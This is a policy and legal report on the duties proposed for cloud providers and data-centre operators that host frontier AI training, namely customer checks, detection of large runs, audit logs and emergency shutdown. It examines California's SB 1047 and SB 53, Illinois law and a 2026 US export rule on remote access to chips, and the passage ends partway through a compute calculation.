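# Duties of Cloud Providers and Data-Centre Operators for Frontier AI Training: Customer Checks, Detection, Logs and Emergency Interruption

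## Who controls the computers behind a frontier training run, and what duties are proposed for them?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies build them by training neural networks. Software passes very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network and repeatedly adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its predictions. A training run is this process from start to finish. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, called AI accelerators, for weeks or months. The chips sit together in a data centre and exchange intermediate results over a very fast network. The developer periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from which the run can resume after a fault.

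Many developers train frontier models on computers rented from a cloud provider or in a data centre that belongs to another company. These providers and operators know who pays, have some measure of how much hardware is running, and can cut it off. Researchers and legislators have therefore proposed four duties for them: to check who their customers are, to recognise very large training runs, to keep audit logs, and to be able to stop a run in an emergency.

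### How large is a frontier run?

The usual measure is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single multiplication or addition on a chip. FLOP in this sense is a quantity, like kilometres driven, whereas operations per second is a speed; some legal texts use both. Four numbers give an estimate of the total:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running

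*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on regulating AI through the companies that supply computing power, estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. That estimate is somewhat high. An H100 has a peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so about 38,000 chips would be enough under the same conditions. A lower assumed peak would explain the difference. With either figure, the customer is conspicuous, and a cloud provider can calculate the scale of the run from its own billing records.

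Legislators use the total computation spent on training as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission may revise that figure. The American threshold was ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. It was set by Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to Heim and colleagues, this threshold kept the burden on existing systems low while covering the next generation.

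The executive order is no longer in force, but later state legislation uses its 10^26 threshold. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that refine a finished model). Illinois adopted the threshold in 2026, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces it to the executive order. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

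### What each company can see and switch off

The developer holds the training code, data and weights, monitors the run's progress, and can end the run with a command and keep the latest checkpoint.

A cloud provider runs the machines and the software that assigns them to customers. Heim and colleagues used interviews, public information and the privacy policies of large and small providers to classify the information these companies hold. Providers hold basic customer details (name, billing address, card data and the IP addresses used to log in) and records of which hardware each customer had and for how many hours. They also measure power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep clusters working properly. Some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers do not normally retain or inspect customers' code and data, and they design their services to avoid doing so.

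Some of this information is easier for a customer to falsify than the rest. A customer could give a false name, but the paper rates chip-hours as very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. A provider can stop a run by revoking an account or withdrawing machines, and providers do this routinely. However, a provider cannot pick out one model among a customer's jobs and stop only that model without looking at customer content.

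When a reseller buys capacity from a cloud provider and rents it to others, the reseller knows the end customer, but the cloud provider has the technical measurements. The provider may see only the reseller's name on the account, and cutting off that account may also cut off customers unconnected to the run in question.

A data-centre operator may supply only a building, electricity, cooling and a network connection to a tenant that owns the servers, in which case the operator knows much less than a cloud provider about how the servers are used.

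| | Cloud provider | Landlord supplying only space and power |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The account holder, with payment and login details | The tenant on the lease, which may be a cloud provider and not the developer |
| Amount of hardware | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Floor space, cabinets, megawatts under contract |
| Activity | Power and traffic for each machine, sometimes chip utilisation | Power draw and heat, by cabinet or by room |
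| Customer content | On its machines, but normally closed to its staff | None |
| What it can switch off | One account, chosen machines or a whole cluster | Power, cooling or connections for a cabinet, a room or the building |

The landlord's column reflects the services the landlord sells. From power draw alone, a landlord could tell that a hall full of equipment had been running hard for two months, but not whose model was running there. An operator that also manages servers or internal networks for its tenants would know more.

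The chip supplier and the electricity utility are further removed from the training run. A chip supplier knows who bought its accelerators, but may not know where they are after a resale. It does not normally see the jobs that run on them. It can refuse further sales or support, but this does not affect a run already under way. The utility meters electricity at the edge of the site. It can disconnect the site, which would cut off every tenant there unless generators or batteries took over.

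Actual arrangements combine these parties in different ways. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, according to Heim and colleagues. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, as its partners described it in 2025, Crusoe builds the site, Oracle leases it and runs the machines, and OpenAI uses them. The site's tenant is therefore a cloud provider, and the developer is that provider's customer. Meta supplied most of its own computing when Heim and colleagues' paper appeared in 2024. A duty that applies only to "customers" would miss hardware that a developer owns and uses itself.

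### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, and they divide the work into four roles.

As a *securer*, a provider protects the model and the data with guards, access controls, firewalls and up-to-date firmware. Heim and colleagues judge that current practice is adequate against opportunistic attackers if the customer does its part, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups.

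A *record keeper* collects and preserves high-level information about who used the infrastructure and how much they used. Most of this information already exists for billing. Governments could use the records to follow trends in AI development, tie computing use to a legal entity, and reconstruct events after an accident.

As a *verifier*, the provider checks a customer's identity and whether the customer's account of its activity fits the measurements. If a developer declares that it used its machines for several small models, none of them over the reporting threshold, the provider can compare that declaration with the pattern of use and report any inconsistency to the regulator.

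The *enforcer* restricts access, which can mean closing an account. The paper also describes milder steps, such as slowing a workload while questions are unresolved, or releasing a large cluster only after the developer proves it has notified the government of the training run.

In this scheme, customer checks and the detection of large runs are part of verification, audit logs are part of record keeping, and emergency interruption is part of enforcement. Security differs somewhat from the other roles because it serves the customer as well as the public. Heim and colleagues keep reporting separate from all four roles. A provider might hold its records privately and hand them over only under a warrant, or the law might require it to report every very large run without being asked. The four roles do not determine which approach applies, though the choice matters a good deal to customers.

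The paper's first reason for regulating compute providers, and not only developers, is that governments depend largely on what developers report about themselves, and developers have growing reasons to obscure it. Providers give governments a second source to check those reports against. Hardware is also easier to control than algorithms and data, because an authority can find it, count it and deny access to it. There are few providers, far fewer than the banks that already run customer checks against money laundering, and each may serve several AI developers. Because providers know how much computing power each customer uses, they can leave nearly all customers alone. Regulating providers is also more flexible than export controls on chips, since a provider can withdraw rented access at any time, while a government cannot easily recall a chip that someone has bought.

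Other industries supply precedents. Airlines verify passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding. Banks do much the same with accounts and payments.

The case has weaknesses, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge several of them. They call their proposal a conceptual model, not a blueprint ready for implementation. It depends on adoption in several countries, because developers could otherwise move their runs to a place with looser rules. The small number of providers also has a drawback. Many of the leading AI companies either are large cloud companies or have close partnerships with one, so a provider may have to report on its most valuable customer, or on itself. Heim and colleagues respond that internal use must count like any other, which deals with the legal definition but does not remove the conflict of interest. The argument from small numbers also weakens if Crowell & Moring's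 projection holds, although 200 models need not mean 200 developers.

When Heim and colleagues published their paper, the power to stop a training run was the least developed part of American law in this area. Executive Order 14110 had started the process of making rules for identifying foreign customers, but they found no explicit authority requiring a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that might later be used maliciously. Existing enforcement powers applied to foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, so they would not have covered a dangerous run by a domestic developer.

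### The cluster clause in California's SB 1047

Section 22604 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the clearest legal text that combines all four duties. Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024. Most of it concerned developers, but this section applied to anyone who "operates a computing cluster". A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version described the section as a set of "know your customer" requirements that included the ability to shut down resources.

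The bill defined a cluster as a set of machines that were connected, directly or through one another, by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second, had a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, and could be used for training AI. The speed and network figures match those that Executive Order 14110 used to decide which clusters their owners had to report. The clause applied whenever a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", whether or not the customer trained anything with it. Initially, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, using compute that cost more than $100 million at market prices, or a sufficiently large fine-tune of such a model.

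In that situation the operator needed written policies and procedures to:

- obtain the prospective customer's identity, its business purpose, its means and source of payment (including card, account or virtual-wallet identifiers) and the email and telephone details that served to verify its identity;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate that information and repeat the assessment before each further use, if the customer repeatedly used this much compute;
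- retain the internet addresses from which the customer accessed or administered the machines, with the date and time of each access or administrative action;
- keep records of its own actions under the clause for seven years and give them to the state Attorney General on request;
- have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources on which the customer was training or operating models.

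The identity requirements were specific, but the detection requirement was limited. The operator had to assess the customer's intention but did not have to compare the customer's answer with what the machines later did. The required logs would have shown who logged in and when, but they did not have to include chip-hours, power draw or traffic between machines, the data that reveal the size of a run.

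The shutdown duty applied to all the customer's models on those resources, not only covered models. The operator had to be able to stop a run, but the clause set no conditions for doing so and named no one who could order it. Developers, by contrast, had to describe in detail when they would carry out a full shutdown and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. For operators, the closest thing to a shutdown order was an injunction, which the Attorney General could seek in court after a violation of the act.

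The definition of a cluster also left a gap. A cluster that just meets the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at 34 percent of peak, reaches 10^26 operations in about 34 days. A cluster half as fast would have fallen outside the clause, although a customer could train a covered model on it in about 68 days. Heim and colleagues had similarly argued that the executive order's high threshold would not capture every cluster capable of training frontier AI.

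The bill also did not define "operates". A landlord supplying only space and power probably did not operate the machines in its building, but it was debatable whether a reseller operated the machines it sold access to.

An operator that breached the clause could have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. The maximum for a first violation is less than 0.05 percent of what a customer would spend on a training run costing more than $100 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and an injunction, which, along with the publicity, would presumably have mattered more to a large cloud company.

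### The veto and the laws that followed

The clause never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to a framework that singled out models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more dangerous, and that the public could gain a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

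In his veto message, the governor mentioned that the bill would bind "those providing the computing power" and did not object, but that is not enough to infer that he approved. The cluster clause relied on the same threshold that he criticised. A provider that sees only how much compute a customer uses has little else by which to judge danger, so if compute is a poor guide, the provider's judgement will be poor too. The veto therefore leaves open whether a governor would accept duties on compute providers under a different trigger.

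Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cluster clause. Its safety duties apply to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained or begun training a model above the threshold, and the heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. SB 53 does not require compute providers to identify customers, keep logs or be able to stop a run. It also drops the requirement that developers themselves have a shutdown capability.

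One provision of SB 53 could again give a third party a role. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that the definition applies. A cloud provider with billing records is an obvious candidate, though the statute does not mention one.

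Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill's engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes beyond California's law by requiring an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. Like California's law, it places no duty on compute providers.

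New York's RAISE Act probably belongs in the same group. Morrison Foerster names it, with SB 53, as a model for the Illinois law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' legislation "substantially harmonized". This is a law firm's general description, which is weaker evidence than the New York statute's wording would be.

The three states can regulate a developer without going through the data centre. Crowell & Moring reads their laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever it is based. This works for a company that releases its models openly and files its documents, but is less effective against a developer that conceals a training run. A provider's records would be most useful in cases of concealment.

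The Illinois act comes close to making that connection. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. The statement must name the developer's significant owners, including anyone who owns 5 percent or more of a privately held developer. The state's emergency management agency will publish a list of developers that have filed. A cloud provider in Illinois could check that list before giving a customer access to a large cluster, but the engrossed text does not require this check.

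## What must a provider find out about its customers?

Looking up a name on a public list of developers is about the simplest customer check, and banks do much more. Before opening an account, they establish who the customer is, who owns it and what the account is for, and they repeat these checks for as long as the account is open. This is called "know your customer", or KYC, and most proposals for checking compute providers' customers borrow from it.

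### The steps of a check

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a cloud provider for 2,000 H100 chips for six months. A thorough check would go roughly as follows.

1. The provider collects the company's legal name, registration number and address, the names of the people who will run the account, and the source of payment.
2. It verifies these details against something the customer does not control, such as the company register or the bank that sends the money.
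3. It traces ownership upwards. The Singapore company may belong to a holding company in another country, which may in turn belong to a firm in Shenzhen.
4. It asks what the customer will run, on how many chips, and for whom.
5. It screens every name it has found against sanctions lists and the US Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods.
6. It repeats the check when the contract comes up for renewal, when the owners change, or when the customer suddenly wants far more capacity.
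7. It reports to the authorities whatever the law requires, and refuses or closes the account if it has to.

A provider can automate much of this. Matching details to a register and screening names are routine for any company that sells to large businesses. Tracing ownership takes longer because some countries keep no public record of who owns a company. The customer's stated purpose is the least reliable item on the list. A customer planning a frontier-scale training run can say that it wants to run a finished chatbot, and no document will prove otherwise, so the provider can only compare the answer with how the customer later uses the machines.

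### Egan and Heim's proposal

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed that the US government have compute providers run these checks on customers who might be developing frontier models. They wanted to give the government early warning of sudden or worrying advances in AI and to close a gap in export controls, which restricted who could buy advanced chips but did little about who could rent them.

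Customer checks for cloud providers were modelled on those in banking. American banks run customer identification programmes under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Since 2018 they have also had to check who is behind a company that opens an account, by identifying anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it and one person who controls it. A bank that suspects a crime files a report with the Treasury, normally within 30 days, and is not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

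Egan and Heim would apply these procedures to computing, but only above a compute threshold. Banks identify everyone who opens an account, however little money they have, whereas the threshold would spare students, start-ups and nearly all ordinary businesses. The government would set the threshold and adjust it as the technology changes, tell providers clearly which records to keep and which customers to report, build enough expertise to run the scheme with the industry, and persuade other countries to adopt something similar.

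The provider has to apply the threshold before the run begins, when it knows the size of the order but not how many operations the customer will perform. It can estimate that number from the size of the order. For example, the Singapore company's 2,000 chips, running for six months at 34 percent of peak speed, would perform about 10^25 operations, roughly the EU threshold.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

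The US Commerce Department turned part of this idea into draft regulations in January 2024, under a long title that begins *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* and goes on to name malicious cyber activity as the emergency. The title reflects the proposal's origin in Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked American targets from them and disappeared before investigators could trace them. The draft also addresses a later concern, from Executive Order 14110, about foreign customers who train large AI models.

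The draft's main requirement was that every US cloud provider maintain a written customer identification programme. For each foreign customer, the provider would have to collect a name, an address and nearly the same payment, contact and login details that the cluster clause in SB 1047 later listed. It would also have to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer.

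American customers were exempt from these requirements, but a provider would first have to establish that a customer was American. The draft also set no minimum size, so a foreign student with a free trial account fell within the identification programme just as a foreign AI company did. Including small accounts makes sense for a rule against hackers, who need only a few cheap servers, but it is very broad as a way of monitoring frontier AI. It also differs from Egan and Heim's proposal.

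A US provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme, and would have to end the relationship if the reseller failed to correct its shortcomings. The reseller would therefore check end customers whom the provider often cannot see.

The AI part of the draft required a provider to report to the Department whenever it knew that a foreign customer was using its service to train a large model that could help in malicious cyber activity. The provider would have 15 days to file. The report would name the customer and describe the training run, including details such as its estimated number of operations and expected dates. The Department left the technical definition of such a model to later guidance, but Executive Order 14110 had supplied a provisional one, based on its thresholds for training runs and clusters.

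The draft also contained "special measures", a term from money-laundering law. The Secretary of Commerce could forbid providers to serve a particular foreign person or customers in a particular foreign jurisdiction, or attach conditions to their accounts, but only on the ground of malicious cyber activity.

The Department appears never to have issued a final version, and the draft binds no one. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to require reports on AI training, but left Executive Order 13984, the legal basis for the identification programme, in place. The Department could therefore still complete the rules aimed at hackers, but it would need a new legal basis for those on frontier models.

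### From selling chips to renting them

Export controls have since become the main route to customer checks in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (Sheppard, National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose quickly among the importers of the most advanced American chips. It adds that companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy these chips but appeared able to rent them in data centres in neighbouring countries.

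BIS took smaller steps first. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises a policy statement that BIS issued in May 2025. Under the statement, a cloud company that trained AI models for Chinese firms was to count as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A red flag is a warning sign that a supplier must look into. In a January 2026 rule on licences for chip sales to China, BIS (2026) asked applicants for information about customer checks and a list of remote end users.

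BIS issued the broad rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in November 2026. In its press release of 15 November, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule was published and took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply at once, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

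### What triggers the licence requirement

The new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations requires a licence for certain shipments of advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company needs the licence if it has "knowledge" that the goods are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for a restricted company.

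Here, a company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Hong Kong counts as part of China. A subsidiary in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen is therefore restricted, wherever it signs its contracts.

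TPP, or total processing performance, measures the speed of a chip. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers that the chip works on. The multiplication puts different number formats on the same footing, since a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers gets the same score either way. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

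TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,000 × 16 = 16,000

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

This agrees with TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A newer chip with twice the TPP would halve the number.

For frontier training, 750 chips is very few. At 34 percent of peak speed, they would need about 15 months to reach 10^25 operations and more than 12 years to reach 10^26. A cluster at the SB 1047 threshold of 10^20 operations per second would hold about 100,000 H100s, or 133 times as many. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the 750-chip threshold "notably low". It notes that companies could export more than twice as much without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded.

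The threshold also differs from those in AI safety laws because TPP measures speed. The rule counts the capacity that a customer can access, however long the customer uses it. A restricted company that rents 10,000 H100s for one week is far above the threshold, although it would perform only about 2 × 10^24 operations. One that rents 700 H100s for two years stays below it but would perform about 1.5 × 10^25. The threshold would therefore be a poor way to find large training runs, though this may not matter much to a government that wants to limit a rival's access to hardware.

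### Adding up sites and customers

BIS counts the capacity of "linked data centers" together. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the BIS definition of these as sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by putting 400 chips in each of two buildings and running them as a single pool. Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites, so a literal reading might cover a good part of an ordinary cloud network.

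WilmerHale describes the total as the access that restricted companies, in the plural, receive at a data centre or a linked group. If that is right, two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together take a data centre over the threshold, at 12.8 million TPP. Neither customer would know this, because only the operator could calculate the total.

The words "to or for" extend the rule to the customers of customers. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that, according to BIS's preamble, they cover an unrestricted customer that trains "super intelligence" models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or supplies such models to one. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for what earlier rules called AI.) For example, a Japanese developer might rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and sell the finished model to a retailer in Shanghai.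 On this reading, the supplier of the chips needs a licence if it knows of the arrangement.

An exemption lets data centres provide restricted companies with any amount of computing power if it is used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to rank products and posts, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. Applying the exemption therefore requires knowing what the customer runs, but BIS has not prescribed a way to find out.

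### The knowledge standard and the data centre that will not answer

Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by deliberately not asking questions.

A note to the new section goes further by requiring suppliers to obtain information from the foreign data centre about its customer checks, and to be able to produce it. The information must cover whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight observe that this is wider than the licence requirement, which depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. A minority shareholder in Beijing with a veto might matter for the check even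 if the parent company is in Dubai.

If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, the supplier must resolve this red flag before shipping. Otherwise BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, and the supplier will need a licence.

The scheme relies mainly on this presumption. BIS has little direct power over a Thai company that runs a data centre in Thailand, for example, but it has strong power over the company's chip suppliers, which now have a reason to refuse a buyer who keeps poor records. The data centre must question its customers if it wants more hardware, and the customers may have to answer for their own clients. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), suppliers and operators may need to identify their customers' customers, and existing contracts may not give them the right to find out.

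### Chips already in place

A check at the time of sale would miss a data centre that takes on a restricted customer a year later. BIS covers this case by treating a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence as a shipment does. The duty falls on whoever possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. WilmerHale notes that this includes an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres abroad run by American companies are not exempt.

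Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient that they are doing so and that it must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The article advises companies to look for changes in use after delivery as well as at the time of export. It is unclear how a chip manufacturer would notice such a change from a distance unless the data centre reported it.

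Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. A&O Shearman say those without one face future export restrictions. BIS refers to data centres that provide a "significant" volume of computing power but does not define "significant", although the natural reading is the 12 million figure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. BIS will judge applications case by case, so an operator cannot tell in advance whether it will have to stop serving a customer in February.

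The same rule adds a separate licence requirement for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of what the data centre does with them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the type, quantity and TPP of the chips. BIS will use them to build up a register of where American companies' chips are in these five countries and who uses them, which is close to the record keeping that Heim and colleagues wanted from cloud providers.

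### May the Department regulate a cloud service?

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS said that it could not, or at least did not, regulate the provision of computing capacity as an export. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user. For example, when a customer in Shanghai logs in to a computer in Johor, no chip, program or blueprint crosses a border. WilmerHale quotes BIS's conclusion that the service "would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. BIS confirmed this view in 2014, and cloud companies relied on it.

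BIS has not openly abandoned that position. Formally, section 744.24 regulates the hardware and attaches a condition to its use. Export law has long contained such conditions. For example, a supplier may need a licence for an ordinary pump if it knows the pump is going to a chemical weapons plant. Seen this way, the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", as BIS calls it.

WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover a service that foreign companies provide, and that it is unclear whether the statute supports all of it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to grant this power. That suggests officials thought they needed new legislation, though agencies also ask legislatures to confirm powers they believe they already have.

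The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had not become law when WilmerHale wrote in November. If it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The rule's legal basis is probably strongest for new shipments, where a physical product moves and the exporter knows what will happen to it. It is weaker for chips that have been in a Malaysian data centre since 2024 and will stay there, because BIS has to treat a change in who logs in as a transfer. The 90-day licences raise a further difficulty because, as WilmerHale note, BIS has not identified which prohibition in the regulations they would lift.

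A different provision, section 744.23, has since October 2023 required a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS maintains that these words always covered a data centre abroad if a restricted company was its exclusive or main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Sheppard's lawyers ridicule the argument as a retroactive ban. Their complaint has some force, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and Legal 500's account states that export controls did not previously bar data centres from offering remote access. BIS can answer that it never dropped the 2023 provision. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that chips "for entities" with headquarters in D:5 countries still needed a licence.

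### Which training runs these rules reach

Egan and Heim wanted customer checks both to oversee frontier AI and to close the gap in export controls. Only the export-control aim has led to a binding federal rule.

| | Proposed rule of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Suppliers of advanced chips and servers and, through them, foreign data centres |
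| Customers at issue | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau |
| Size threshold | None for identification; a later technical definition for reports on AI training | More than 12 million aggregate TPP |
| Main consequence | Records, reports and possible special measures | A licence requirement |
| Status in December 2026 | Draft, apparently never completed | In force, with comments open |

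The rule in force is narrow, as three cases show. It does not cover a Californian developer that trains a model on 100,000 chips in Texas. A French developer that rents 20,000 chips in Sweden may have to answer questions about its owners, but nobody needs a licence unless a restricted company is behind the work. The rule does cover a Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips in Johor.

If the same Chinese company rents its 1,000 chips in Virginia, section 744.24 does not seem to apply, because the rule concerns data centres abroad. The 2024 draft would have covered that customer. At least under this section, American law is therefore stricter about a Chinese company using American chips in Malaysia than in Virginia.

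BIS's checks cover who owns the customer and where the benefit goes, not safety. A supplier's file under section 744.24 need not record whether the customer is training a new model, how large the run is or what precautions the developer has taken. The file could help a safety regulator identify the customer using a cluster, but the regulator would need another law to obtain it and other evidence to learn what the cluster was being used for.

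### Cost, shell companies and other clouds

Cost is the most common complaint about customer checks. Holland & Knight expect a significant new compliance burden for chip designers, exporters, data-centre operators and cloud providers. Egan and Heim answer that very few customers would meet their threshold of thousands of rented chips, and that a provider already knows those customers well because it negotiates contracts with them. This is a good answer for the scheme they proposed, but a weaker one for the American texts. The 2024 draft had no threshold for identification. Under the November rule, the threshold decides whether a supplier needs a licence, but the supplier must still ask about the ownership of all the data centre's customers. An operator with 5,000 small customers has to screen all of them to show that the restricted ones together account for fewer than 750 chips.

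Shell companies are a harder problem. A restricted company can set up a firm in an unrestricted country, appoint local directors and hide its ownership behind nominees. Criminals do the same to banks, which have had decades to learn how to stop them. The cost of computing does make shell companies easier to spot. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 750 H100s cost about $13 million a year, and the 38,000 chips of a 90-day frontier run would cost about $164 million. A six-month-old firm with no products and no known investors will struggle to explain where that money comes from.

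A genuine business that secretly rents chips for a restricted company is much harder to catch. It has real directors and accounts and a plausible reason to rent chips, and tracing its ownership doesn't reveal the restricted company, which is its client and not its owner. BIS tries to cover such cases with the words "to or for" and a knowledge standard that includes high probability. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing. The customer may lie, but the authorities could later prosecute the false answer if someone discovers it.

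Critics of checks on cloud providers also warn that customers will move to providers that ask fewer questions. This was a serious weakness of the 2024 draft, which bound only American companies and their resellers. A foreign customer who disliked the questions could have gone to a European or Asian cloud with the same Nvidia chips. The November rule largely prevents this because it attaches to the chips and so applies to data centres of any nationality. A manufacturer cannot avoid it by building American chips into a foreign server, since BIS has ruled out the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content.

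Customers could still turn to chips that the United States does not control. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export law, according to Mondaq, though a Chinese company in China has little reason to heed the warning. Customers could also look for countries whose governments tolerate evasion. Commerce has said it will watch for such governments and may respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA. The same outlet reported that Malaysia's trade minister wants data centres there to disclose their chip imports and power use. If governments require such disclosures, the checks will depend less on American suppliers' questionnaires.

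A customer might instead stay below the threshold at every data centre, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, none of which would see the others' records. BIS's one remaining tool for this is to inform a company in writing that it needs a licence to supply specified items to a particular person or destination. But BIS must first suspect the customer, and no operator has to send it the information it would need to add up the five contracts.

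Chip suppliers and data centres are checking customers whose business they want, so they may be content with a signed form. BIS has tried to counter this with the presumption of knowledge and the threat to a data centre's future supply of chips. Those penalties should strongly deter an operator that plans to keep buying hardware, but they would matter less to one set up for a single customer, which has all the chips it needs and may not expect to be in business for long.

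## How can a provider recognise a frontier-scale training run without reading customer data?

To check what a customer says it will run, a provider has to establish how much computing the customer has used and whether the customer used it to train a model or to run a finished one (inference). Billing records are enough to estimate the amount. Telling training from inference requires measurements of the chips or the power supply, and the evidence for those methods is newer and weaker.

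### Counting chip-hours

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has performed. The number of chips and the hours come from its billing records, but it has to assume how fast the chips ran. Suppose that an H100 achieves 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. This is an assumption, and slightly more generous than the 34 percent in the earlier examples. For a run of 10^26 operations:

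10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

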